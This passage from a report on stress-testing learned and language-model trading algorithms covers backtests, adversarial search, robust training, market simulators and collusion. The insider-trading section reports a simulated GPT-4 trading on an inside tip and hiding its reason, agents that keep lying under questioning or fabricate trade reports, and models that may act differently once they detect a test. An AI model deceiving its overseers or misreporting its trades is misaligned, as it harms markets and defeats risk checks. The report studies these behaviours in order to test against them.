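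The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that memory had no statistically detectable effect on one model's return forecasts after its December 2023 cutoff. But the developer's stated cutoff can be too early. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's answers to the FinCutBench questions indicate that its financial knowledge extends to June. A desk that tested it on dates from March onward would have included months partly covered by its training data.

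Market data from after a model's knowledge ends are also scarce. In early December 2026, a risk manager can test a model whose knowledge ends in June on about five months of such data, or 105 trading days. If the model has no failures in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the daily failure rate, or one failure every 35 trading days. When the developer releases a newer model, the count starts again.

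### Trading in 2026

Wang's most recent test ran for 217 trading days, from 2 January to 11 November 2026. Each agent could trade shares in 56 large US companies once a week. The market rose, with a sell-off in March, and a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1% with a largest drawdown of 8.9%. Three of the six models had training cutoffs before the test, and the other three during it. The models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, all below the fund's return, partly because the agents kept an average of 43% of their money in cash.

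Across 91 runs covering 2020, 2022 and 2026, no agent earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain. This is fairly strong evidence against large, consistent skill in these models, though a small edge would not show up in a year of data. It is much weaker evidence about how they would behave in a crisis, because the 2026 period contained at most one mild stress episode.

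Live tests avoid the memory problem. Published ones are often short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), for example, ran for 50 days. In *AI-Trader* (2025), which covered US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, most agents had poor returns and weak risk management. The largest record comes from two platforms described by their operator in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). On the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. On the second, several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives over 69 days, mostly with simulated money at live prices.

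The second group did not adjust its leverage for volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six bands, from the calmest markets to the most volatile, and median leverage was 5 in every band. In the calmest markets, a typical hourly price move of 0.31% therefore changed the value of the agent's stake by about 1.5%, while in the most volatile a typical move of 1.75% changed it by almost 9%. Liquidations, in which the platform closes a position because losses have used up too much of the deposit, made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses.

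These figures probably understate the danger, because the simulated accounts paid no extra cost for trading in thin markets and the platform liquidated them later than a real exchange would have. The agents also tended to act together. On the first platform, 1,544 accounts bought the same token within an hour. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a few hundred similar agents caused flash crashes.

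### When the same inputs give different trades

The example policy always returns the same orders for the same inputs. A language model may not, because it usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Barton and colleagues gave models the same market situations three times each and required them to trade. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed what it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35% of situations. Two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. The changes had no measurable effect on average results, but the choices were no better than chance anyway.

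Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation between runs. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) explains that small rounding differences can still change an answer, and that one different early trade can alter every decision after it. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

A single replay of a crash is a poor test of a language-model agent. If the agent would double its position in 5% of replays, one replay has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The risk manager needs 59 replays without a doubling to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Those replays measure how much the agent's behaviour varies within one crash, but they still test it on only that crash.

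Small changes to the prompt, the text the model receives before each decision, can also greatly affect how it trades. Wang added one rule asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. GPT-5.6 Luna then held less in shares in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points, and its largest drawdown was 9.4 points smaller. The layout of the information a model sees also affects its choices. One screen shown to Barton and colleagues' agents listed the three assets with the biggest gains, and the agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed.

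Other instructions did not control risk the way the cash rule appeared to. Barton and colleagues required agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation, but the agents did so in only 45% of the decisions that opened a position, and the requirement did not change the position sizes they chose. Positions opened with the statement ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those opened without it. According to the operator, this is because agents stated the distance mainly when they were about to trade aggressively.

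A provider can also update the model without announcing it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists such updates among the reasons that identical inputs can give different outputs. The risk manager can ask for a fixed version of the model and keep a copy of every prompt. If the model or the prompts change, the earlier tests no longer apply, just as the example policy's clean record would no longer apply after retraining.

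### Insider trading under pressure

In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at a simulated firm that was pressing it for better results. The model received an inside tip, traded on it, and hid the reason for the trade from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the likelihood of the trade depended heavily on the model's standing instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such conduct.

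That paper argues that the experiment shows a model continuing a story about a dishonest trader, and does not establish that the model itself intended to deceive. This is a fair objection to broad claims about what models want, but it is less reassuring to a firm, because an agent that is only playing a dishonest trader can still send an illegal order.

Later researchers have used the simulation to study the stages of misconduct separately. *When Agents Collude* (2026) gives the agent the same trading decision under different pressures. In one version the firm threatens to shut the agent down, in another regulators are watching closely, and in a third the agent has already refused to use the tip. The tests record whether the agent trades, whether it lies in its report, and whether it keeps lying when questioned. A risk manager could run the same kind of test on the desk's agent, using the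 firm's own instructions and a planted tip.

False reports also occur in live trading without an insider tip. On the first platform that Barton and colleagues describe, 13.3% of trades came with fabricated information early on, and 6.1% did three weeks later. On the second, agents reported income from payments the platform did not make, and one opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions its user had deleted. These look more like errors than attempts to hide something, but the risk manager should still work out profits and positions from the exchange's trade records rather than the agent's reports.

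Recent models often detect that they are being tested, so an agent that refuses to use an inside tip in paper trading might still use one when trading real money. Paper trading is easy to detect when every order fills immediately at the quoted price, and replacing share names with labels such as asset_0006 makes it even easier.

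## Searching for the worst market and training against it

The example policy's ten years of data contain only four crises, so backtesting can show how it handles only those four. To test it in others, a risk manager can construct severe markets and run the policy in them, or have a computer search for markets in which the policy fails. The desk can then train the policy on the worst markets the search finds. These methods all rely on simulation, so their results depend on how accurately the simulator models prices and orders in a crisis.

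### Replays, invented crises and reverse stress tests

A *historical replay* is a backtest on a past crisis, such as the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Nobody can dismiss the scenario as impossible, because it happened. But the next crisis will be different, and as in any backtest, other traders do not respond to the policy's trades.

A *hypothetical scenario* is a crisis that someone invents. For example, the index might fall 10% in an hour while bids shrink to a twentieth of their usual size. If the policy held 500 contracts throughout, it would lose $15 million. Such a scenario can include events unlike any in the data, but only those its inventor thinks of.

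In a *reverse stress test*, the firm picks a failure and works out what market conditions would cause it. Suppose the failure is losing the whole $10 million deposit behind the position. If the policy holds 500 contracts and can't sell any, a 6.7% price fall would cause that loss. If it can sell one contract every ten seconds, selling them all takes 83 minutes. It holds 250 contracts on average over that time, so the price would have to fall steadily by 13.3% to cause the same loss. The firm then has to judge which of these combinations of price fall and selling speed could plausibly happen.

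That arithmetic assumes the policy sells as fast as it can. The real policy might buy more, or sell and then buy back. Nobody can work backwards from a loss through 73,000 parameters to the market that would produce it. A reverse stress test of a learned policy therefore has to try many markets and see which ones lead to the failure.

### Stress tests that measure reactions

Hall argues that stress tests of learned trading algorithms should measure more than losses. He wants firms and regulators to use the tests to learn an algorithm's *reaction function*, which is how its orders respond to changes in the market. He points out that we can predict people when we understand how they react, without interpreting the firing of their brain cells.

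A dangerous policy can pass a test that records only losses. Suppose the policy starts with no position and sells 500 contracts as soon as the index begins to fall. If the index drops another 5%, the policy makes $7.5 million and passes. A test that also recorded its orders would show that it sells into falling markets, which is the behaviour Hall worries about in his imagined trader Flo.

To measure the reaction function, the risk manager could hold most inputs fixed and vary a few. For example, they could set the position to zero, vary the price fall from 0% to 10% and bids from 5% to 100% of normal, and record the policy's orders at each combination. But a neural network can react sharply between two neighbouring points on this grid, so Hall wants testers to use adversarial techniques, which search for the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

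He also wants firms to repeat the tests. A network that continues to learn can lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data (catastrophic forgetting), and other learning algorithms can influence what it learns. Freezing the policy's parameters prevents both problems, which is a good reason for the desk to do it.

### A second learner that looks for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* automates the search. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software, where dangerous encounters are too rare to find by random simulation. A second learner, the adversary, controls the market and learns to make the policy fail. For the example policy, it could work like this:

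1. The simulator starts a trading day, and the policy sends its usual orders.
2. Each minute, the adversary chooses the next price move and how many bids other traders cancel.
3. The simulator applies these changes, fills orders and updates the policy's position.
4. At the end of the day, the adversary receives a score.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary to make high-scoring sequences more likely, and a new day begins.

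The score is

score = Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ) − penalty

where *x*ₜ is the adversary's choice in minute *t* and *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability that a model of the market gives to that choice. The penalty is zero if the policy fails. Otherwise it is large, and larger the further the policy was from failing, which tells the adversary whether it is getting closer. Without the first term, the adversary could just make the index fall 50% in a minute. With it, the highest score goes to the most probable path that ends in failure.

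Suppose the policy holds 500 contracts, failure means losing $3 million, and price moves in the model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05% a minute. A 2% fall over ten minutes takes ten moves of four standard deviations each. A move of *k* standard deviations lowers the score by *k*²/2 compared with no move, so this path lowers it by 80 points. Spreading the fall over 100 minutes lowers the score by only 8 points, and over the whole 390-minute session by about 2.

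If the policy sells during fast falls but keeps buying during slow ones, the adversary will therefore find a slow slide. That result would be useful to a risk manager who had tested only sudden crashes. But the search favors slow slides partly because the market model uses a bell curve, and a model with occasional jumps might make a sudden crash the more probable path.

The method only requires running the policy, so it works on an opaque one. An adversary can exploit mistakes in the simulator, such as orders that fill at out-of-date prices, so someone has to check that each failure could happen in a real market. The adversary also tends to find the same failure repeatedly unless the tester rewards it for finding new ones. If it finds nothing, the policy may be safe, or the adversary may not have searched well enough.

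### Turning failures into a probability

A risk manager cannot tell from a list of failures how often to expect one. Ordinary simulation can estimate this by running the policy on many random days and counting failures, but it is slow when failures are rare. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous days more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a market path *x* under the market model, and *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered model that produces more crashes. After *n* runs, the estimated failure probability is

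(1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *F*ᵢ is 1 if the policy failed in run *i* and 0 if it did not. A failure on a path that the altered model makes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as only one-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the policy always holds 500 contracts and fails if the index falls more than 4% in a day, which would lose more than $6 million. If daily returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero and volatility of 1%, the chance of failure on any day is about 1 in 31,600, or once in 125 years. Ordinary simulation needs about 3.2 million days to estimate this chance with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the altered model lowers the average daily return to −4%, half the simulated days end in failure, and about 450 days give the same precision.

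The estimate is precise only for the assumed market model, though. Suppose another model keeps the 1% chance of a fall greater than 2.33%, but its larger falls follow the power law from extreme value theory with a tail index of 3. A fall of more than 4% then happens about once every two years instead of once every 125. Running more simulations will not show which model is right.

The altered model must also cover every way the policy can fail. If the policy also fails when the index rises 4%, a simulation centred on falls will almost never produce that failure, and the estimate will be too low with no visible sign of a problem.

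Long paths are also a problem because the correction multiplies at every step. If the altered model makes each second's market move just 1% more likely than the original did, the ratio of the two models' probabilities over a session of 23,400 seconds is about 10¹⁰¹. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. In practice, the tester has to limit the changes to a few important moments, such as the start of a crash.

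### Small changes to the order book

An adversary can also look for the smallest change that alters a model's output, however improbable that change is. The result is an *adversarial input*, like the altered panda photograph in Hall's speech. If the tester can read a network's parameters, they can use calculus to find the most harmful direction to push each input. Pushing 20 order-book inputs slightly in these directions can have 20 times the effect of pushing one. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and typically have only about 4.5 times the effect.

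Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in 2020 that small additional orders could mislead trading models. They trained models to predict short-term price movements from order-book data, then calculated which orders to add to the recorded book. The experiment used past data, so it did not show that anyone could profit from such orders on a live exchange. An attacker would need to know a good deal about the target model, and other traders might accept the misleading orders before the attacker could cancel them.

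This would be spoofing, but a firm can't rely on rivals obeying the law. The risk manager can search the example policy for adversarial inputs that cost an attacker little, such as an extra 20 contracts at the fifth-best price. The desk can then add these inputs to the training data. This usually helps against similar inputs, but a new search may find others.

### Synthetic markets and rare crashes

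A simulator needs many market paths, and four real crises supply only a few. A *generative model* learns from past data to produce artificial data with similar patterns. One common type, the generative adversarial network, trains two networks together. The generator turns random numbers into price histories, and the discriminator classifies histories as real or generated. Training improves both until the discriminator can no longer easily tell them apart.

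Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, built such a generator for nine exchange-traded funds covering shares, commodities and currencies. It takes in 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates, so a user can change the economic conditions and see what prices it produces. Its artificial data matched real data better than data from five earlier generators on several measures. The average error in the correlations between funds was 0.26 with the basic version, compared with 0.37 for TimeGAN, a well-known earlier model. The error in reproducing the tendency of large price moves to follow other large moves was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for TimeGAN.

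None of these measures checks how often the generator produces a crash. During training, the generator also learns to match the average and variance of real data, which depend mostly on ordinary days. A generator could do well on every test in the study and still produce far too few large falls.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Many networks can stretch differences between their inputs by no more than some fixed factor. If a generator built from such a network is fed random numbers that follow a bell curve, its largest outputs must eventually become rare about as fast as a bell curve's do. Suppose the generator correctly produces falls of more than 3% on 1% of days, but its tail follows a bell curve. It would then produce a fall of more than 7% about once in 150,000 years. The S&P 500 had more than one such fall between 1987 and 1996.

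The desk can feed the generator random numbers with heavier tails, or adjust its output to follow a power law. Either change makes large falls more common, but the desk, rather than the generator, then determines their frequency, usually from the same uncertain estimate of the tail index.

Real data can't confirm that a generator produces large falls at the right rate either. If the ten years contain one fall of more than 7%, the true frequency could, at 95% confidence, be anything from once in 1.8 years to once in about 400, and a generator anywhere in that range would be consistent with the record. The risk manager can still reject a generator that never produces such a fall. It is even harder to check whether bids disappear and correlations rise in the right way during an artificial crash. Synthetic data are therefore more useful for finding ways the policy could fail than for estimating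 how often it will.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average score in the training market. *Robust training* looks for the policy whose worst result across a set of markets is as good as possible:

max over π of [ min over *m* in *M* of *J*(π, *m*) ]

Here π is a policy, *M* is the set of markets, and *J*(π, *m*) is the average score of policy π in market *m*. In practice, training alternates between using an adversary to search for the worst market in the set and improving the policy's score in that market.

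The table gives invented average daily profits for three versions of the example policy.

| Version | Calm market | Volatile market | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | $60,000 | $20,000 | −$3,000,000 |
| Moderate | $40,000 | $30,000 | −$400,000 |
| Barely trades | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$20,000 |

If crashes occur on one day in 2,500 and volatile markets on about one in ten, the aggressive version has the highest average profit, about $55,000 a day. If the set contains only the calm and volatile markets, robust training picks the moderate version, whose worst result is a profit of $30,000. Adding the crash changes the choice to the version that barely trades. The probability of the crash doesn't affect this choice, because the formula depends only on the worst market in the set.

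### Sets that include the policy's own market impact

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) used robust training to prepare a policy for market impact, the price changes that its own orders cause. Recorded data leave out these changes, so Ma and Huang's set of possible markets allows the probabilities of the next price to differ somewhat from those in the data.

The shape of the set affects what the policy learns. Suppose that in the data, the price has a 25% chance of rising after a purchase and a 25% chance of falling. If a symmetric set allows a 35% chance of a rise and a 15% chance of a fall, it must also allow the reverse. But buying tends to push prices up. In the worst case, the policy then trains against a fall that its own purchase would not have caused, and may learn to avoid good trades. Ma and Huang instead used an elliptical set, stretched in the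 direction the order is likely to move the price.

They trained policies on a year of data without market impact and tested them from June to December 2022 with simulated impact.

| Sharpe ratio | Meta | Microsoft | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.74 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| Symmetric set | −0.28 | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| Elliptical set | 2.48 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Simple momentum rule | −0.95 | 1.10 | 1.69 |

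On Meta, training with the symmetric set turned a profitable policy into a losing one. The elliptical set did better than ordinary training in all three cases, but on the S&P 500 fund a simple rule that buys after prices rise did slightly better than the elliptical set. Over half a year, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the smaller differences mean little. A smaller set makes overly cautious policies less likely, but Ma and Huang acknowledge that they can't rule them out.

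### Robust market making in easy and difficult shares

*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) is the study closest to the example policy. Its market maker chooses the price and size of its buy and sell orders once a minute. A model learned from past data predicts the next minute's market, and the set contains all predictions within a certain distance of that model's. One setting controls the size of the set and another controls how widely the worst case spreads across possible markets. The second had much more influence on how the policy traded.

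They first trained policies in a calm simulated market and tested them there and in five disturbed ones. With the settings that had the best validation Sharpe ratio, robust training raised the Sharpe ratio in all six markets, by 23% in the calm one and 82% when sell orders surged. In the surge, it also cut the average end-of-day position from 125 to 53 shares. With the settings that had the highest validation profit, robust training lowered the Sharpe ratio in three of the six markets.

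The simulated market was far too easy to profit in. In its calm version, which used typical values from Apple's trading data, the ordinary policy's average daily profit was 38 times its standard deviation. On real Apple data from 2019, the ordinary policy's Sharpe ratio was 0.58.

For the tests on real data, Chen and colleagues chose two heavily traded shares, Apple and Tesla, and two that trade less, the spice maker McCormick and the software company Twilio. They used data from 2019, a fairly calm year, and 2020, the year of the Covid crash. The table shows the Sharpe ratios.

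| Share and year | Ordinary training | Robust, chosen for profit | Robust, chosen for Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 2019 | 0.58 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Apple 2020 | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 |
| Tesla 2019 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 4.74 |
| Tesla 2020 | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 |
| McCormick 2019 | −0.66 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| McCormick 2020 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Twilio 2019 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Twilio 2020 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 |

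Robust training helped in seven of the eight comparisons for Apple and Tesla. It had almost no effect on McCormick's Sharpe ratio, and for Twilio in 2020 the result depended on how the researchers chose the settings. They argue that a cautious market maker in a thinly traded share misses too many of its few chances to trade. That is plausible, but two liquid and two thinly traded shares are too few to separate the effect of liquidity from other differences between the companies.

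Choosing a policy for its higher Sharpe ratio could also reduce profit. The policy chosen this way made 79% less profit than the ordinary one for Tesla in 2019, and about 50% less for Apple in 2020.

For a risk manager, the study's most important omission is *adverse selection*, the tendency of a market maker's orders to fill just before the price moves against it. This is one of the main ways market makers lose money in a crisis. In a crash, their buy orders fill because others are rushing to sell. The study assumed, even in its tests on real data, that the chance of a fill depended only on the order's distance from the middle price.

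### Training on shifting order flow

*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, September 2026) models the order book in more detail, including each order's place in the queue. In the basic market, buy and sell orders are equally likely. In the harder one, the share of buy orders jumps to a new level between 20% and 80% about every 60 orders. The market maker can't see this share. It can hold at most eight units, long or short.

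The results below are percentages of the average profit earned by a policy trained and tested in the basic market. In the harder market, the same policy lost an average of 39% because it kept buying from sellers until it reached its position limit. A policy trained in the harder market made 37%. But that policy also received an estimate of the current balance between buyers and sellers and a measure of how exposed its own orders were, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the training from that of the extra information.

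The researchers then continued training on a pool of 256 scenarios, choosing those with poor results more often. This raised average profit by about 14% in a test where the length of each phase varied more, and by 17% in a test where pressure from one side also tended to persist. Profit varied about a quarter less in both tests. Compared with the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen scenarios, the profit gains were 9.4% and 7.0%, but each kind of training was run only once.

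The tests varied how long the pressure lasted, but the share of buy orders always stayed between 20% and 80%. A market with 95% sell orders would be outside anything covered in the policy's training or testing. The simulated traders also placed orders at random rather than strategically, and the profits excluded fees and the cost of selling any remaining position.

### An adversary that controls the economy

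In a study that appeared in January, Xia and colleagues gave their adversary control of the economic indicators fed into the generator. It changes them to reduce the trading policy's profit. The policy can't see the changes and has to infer the state of the market from prices. Each day it can buy, bet on a fall or hold nothing.

In tests on data from 2021 to 2024, the policy trained this way had a higher Sharpe ratio on all nine funds than one trained with random changes to the indicators. On the S&P 500 fund, its Sharpe ratio was 1.20, compared with 0.78 for the other policy, and its largest drawdown was 12%, compared with 18%. This suggests that searching for harmful changes works better than adding random ones. But the nine results are not independent, because they cover the same years and three of the funds hold US shares.

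The study presents its method as reliable in extreme events such as the Covid pandemic, but the volatile period it examines is in 2022. The March 2020 crash was in the validation data, and the test data contained no comparable crash.

### What the worst case leaves out

If training solved the robust formula exactly, the policy would have a guaranteed minimum average score in every market in the set. The guarantee would not cover any other market, and nobody knows whether the next crisis will be in the set. A desk that trains the example policy on price falls of up to 5% has no guarantee for a fall of 6%, or for a fall of 3% in which bids vanish faster than in training.

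Widening the set can reduce returns. Xia and colleagues also tested an older method in which the adversary changes the policy's inputs directly, without a generator to keep them realistic. On the gold fund, a policy trained this way had a largest drawdown of only 2.8%, but it earned 1.4% a year, against 9.0% for the policy trained with the generator. On a fund that tracks the British pound, it earned 0.1% a year. A firm could get much the same safety by giving the policy a smaller position limit, which is cheaper and easier to check.

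Even inside the set, the guarantee is only approximate, because the learned adversary can miss the worst market and the policy network may not have found the best response. The risk manager should therefore run a separate search with a different adversary after training. A failure inside the set is strong evidence that the training did not work as intended.

Despite this objection, robust training can still be useful, though it doesn't prove that the algorithm is safe. The desk could train the policy with sets of several sizes and report how much profit each one costs in ordinary markets. If protection against a 5% fall costs 10% of profit and protection against a 20% fall costs 90%, the risk manager might accept the first set and use a hard position limit for larger falls. The reverse stress test can help with this choice because it identifies the falls that would use up the firm's deposit.

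Training against a crisis also means the desk can no longer use it as a test. If the desk trains the example policy on two of its four stress episodes and the policy passes the other two, the upper bound on its chance of failure in the next crisis is 78%, compared with 53% if all four had been held out and passed. The desk can generate thousands of artificial crises as replacements, but passing those only shows that the policy can handle the kinds of crises the generator produces, and the desk has only four real ones to check the generator against.

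## Simulated markets that react to the algorithm

A replay of recorded prices leaves out market impact and the reactions of other traders. If the example policy sells 500 contracts during a replayed crisis, the next second's order book is still the one the exchange recorded.

This matters especially for the example policy because one of its inputs is the last minute's price change. FMSB gives an illustrative case of a learned market maker that treats a short-term price move as a trading signal, even though its own trading is driving the move, and trades faster. This loop can't start in a replay, so a backtest could miss the fault.

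### The cost of selling 500 contracts

A common estimate of market impact is the square-root formula:

impact = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the number of contracts sold, *V* is the number that trade in a day, σ is the daily volatility and *Y* is a constant, usually close to 1. Studies of large orders in many markets have found roughly this pattern, in which selling four times as much only doubles the impact.

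If 1.5 million contracts trade on a normal day, volatility is 1% and *Y* is 1, selling the policy's full position lowers the price by 1% × √(500/1,500,000), or 0.018%, which is about one index point. The first contracts sell at better prices than the last ones, so the average loss is two-thirds of that drop, or about $18,000 on $150 million.

In a crisis, volatility might be 5%, and perhaps only 15,000 contracts a day would go to buyers who want to keep them. The table uses 15,000 for *V* in the second and third rows.

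| Forced sale | Price fall by the end | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 contracts on a normal day | 0.018% | $18,000 |
| 500 contracts in a crisis | 0.9% | $913,000 |
| The same, while 19 other firms each sell 500 | 4.1% | $4.1 million |

A replay would show no impact in any of these cases. In the last one, impact alone costs more than the policy's daily loss limit of $3 million.

The 15,000 is a guess, but using the recorded volume would be worse. Volume often rises in a crash, as it did in the Flash Crash, and the formula would then wrongly predict that selling moves the price less. The formula also predicts the same impact whether a sale takes an hour or a second. It works best for large orders that a firm splits up and trades gradually, and less well for forced sales.

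A tester can subtract an impact charge from the profits in a replay, as Gençay did. But the policy's sales still don't affect the recorded bids or the price movement it reads a second later. They can affect both only in a simulator where other traders respond.

### Building a market from simulated traders

An *agent-based simulator* contains many simulated traders, each with its own rule for sending orders to a simulated exchange. ABIDES, which researchers at Georgia Tech released in 2019, is a well-known example. A simulator for the example policy's future might include:

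- noise traders, who buy and sell at random;
- value traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate of what the index is worth and sell when it is above;
- trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls;
- market makers, who quote on both sides and lower their quotes as they accumulate contracts;
- an institution that gradually sells a large holding.

The example policy joins them as one more trader. The simulated exchange matches orders as a real one does, filling the oldest offer first when prices are equal. If the policy sells 120 contracts and uses up the best bids, the simulated market makers hold more contracts and face a thinner book, so they lower their quotes. Trend followers then sell in response to the fall. One second later, the policy receives an order book that its own order helped create.

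Someone has to choose how many traders of each type there are, how often they trade and how strongly they react. Calibration means adjusting these settings until statistics from the simulated market are close to those from the real one. A computer tries many combinations and keeps the one with the smallest

distance = Σ *w*ᵢ × (simulated statistic *i* − real statistic *i*)²

where the weights *w*ᵢ set how much each statistic matters.

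Developers then check the simulator against stylised facts, which are patterns that appear in most real markets. Returns in one minute are almost useless for predicting the direction of the next. Large moves are more common than a bell curve implies, and they cluster in time. Volume is high when volatility is high. Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, because institutions split up their trades. Testers can also check the gap between the best bid and offer, the number of contracts at each price, and whether large simulated orders follow the square-root formula. This last check is especially useful if nobody used the formula to build the simulator.

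MarS, a 2024 simulator from Microsoft researchers, uses a generative model instead of hand-written traders. The model learned from recorded orders to generate each order from the ones before it, much as a language model generates the next word. An exchange program matches the generated orders with those of the algorithm under test. Each new order therefore depends on a market that the algorithm has already changed, whereas the generative models in the previous section produce price histories that an algorithm cannot affect.

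This avoids having to guess the traders' rules, but the model's reactions are only as good as the patterns in its data. In real data, heavy selling often accompanies bad news, so a model trained on those data may follow the policy's sales with more selling even when there is no news in the simulation. The model will also generate orders after a sale larger than any in its training data, but those orders may not be realistic.

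### Why a match on ordinary days is not enough

Suppose two simulators both show bids for 100 contracts at every quarter-point below the current price on a normal day. In one, all the bids come from value traders who stay through a crash. In the other, 90% come from market makers who cancel when the index falls 3% in an hour. The two markets can have the same volatility, volume and price impact on nearly every day in the record, so a risk manager cannot use calibration to choose between them.

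If the policy has to sell 500 contracts after such a fall and no new bids arrive, it uses up the bids at five price levels in the first simulator and loses an average of half a point per contract, or $12,500 in total. In the second, it uses up the bids at 50 levels and loses about $153,000. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about traders' behaviour that can't be tested with data from ordinary days.

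Matching more stylised facts doesn't fix this. A simulator can produce clustered volatility and heavy tails for the wrong reasons, for example because its designers programmed occasional bursts of random orders. The statistics would look right, but the bursts would not depend on what the policy did.

A better check is to calibrate the simulator on data from before a real crisis, add the event that triggered it, and see whether the simulator reproduces what followed. For 6 May 2010, the tester could calibrate on the morning's data, then add an order to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume. A good simulator should show bids disappearing and the price recovering after a short pause. If it doesn't, the risk manager has a strong reason not to use it for crashes. Success is weaker evidence, because the developers knew what had happened and may have adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the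 day. There are also only a few crises on which to test it.

### Collusion without communication

The traders in these simulators usually follow fixed rules, but real rivals may be learning at the same time as the policy, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, argues that studying each learning algorithm alone is not enough, because other algorithms make up much of the environment each one learns from.

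Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators know an asset's true value. The other participants are noise traders, a market maker, and investors who trade on price without information about the asset's value. The speculators are simple reinforcement-learning programs. Each keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. The programs cannot send each other messages.

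The speculators would all earn more if they all traded less. Suppose two of them know that an asset is $10 too cheap, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 2.5 units, the price rises by $5 and each earns $12.50. If they compete, each buys about 3.33 units and earns $11.11. But if one buys only 2.5 units, the other can earn $14.06 by buying 3.75, so ordinary competition should push both towards buying more.

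When there was little noise trading and many of the uninformed investors, the programs avoided this with a *price trigger*. They all traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level that this caution would produce. When the price moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits. In the two-trader example, cheating gains $1.56 once, but each round of punishment costs $1.39, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The programs can learn this behavior without any concept of punishment, since training only has to raise their estimates for actions that were profitable over time.

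Price triggers fail when noise trading is heavy, because a sudden price move might have nothing to do with a rival. In those markets, the programs still earned more than they would have under competition, but because of over-cautious learning. Say an aggressive strategy earns $10 on average, but each round brings either a $110 gain or a $90 loss, while a cautious strategy always earns $6. The program updates its estimate like this:

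new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest profit

To keep the example short, this leaves out future profits. If the program starts with a correct estimate of $10 for the aggressive strategy, one bad round lowers it to zero. The cautious strategy now looks better, so the program rarely tries the aggressive one again and doesn't correct its mistake. A good round raises the estimate to $20, but then the program keeps using the strategy, and later results correct the error. Bad luck therefore affects the program for longer than good luck does. When all the programs drop their aggressive strategies this way, they trade less and all profit.

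Dou and colleagues call the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the over-cautious learning "artificial stupidity". They ran 1,000 simulations at each level of noise and scored profits on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Average profits fell between 0 and 1 at every noise level, and were highest when noise was very low or very high. With price triggers, the extra profit came mainly from the uninformed investors, and with over-cautious learning it came mainly from the noise traders. Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

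Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. He has a point about the word, but the harm to other investors is the same whatever we call it, and the absence of an agreement makes the behavior harder to police. Goldstein says regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent, and he thinks they may have to change that approach.

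It is less clear how often this would happen in a real market. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At the example policy's pace of one decision a second, that is 3.4 to about 8,500 years of trading. The programs also all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, though the researchers say collusion doesn't strictly require this. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

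Goldstein is more confident about applying these results outside the laboratory than results from human subjects, who may act differently because they know they are in an experiment. But the same algorithm can still behave differently in a real market, where competitors enter and leave, rules change, and conditions rarely stay stable for 20 million rounds.

Freezing the example policy's parameters would stop it from learning to collude during live trading. But if the desk retrains it every month on recent data, the policy still learns from its rivals, just more slowly.

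### Planning ahead against trend followers

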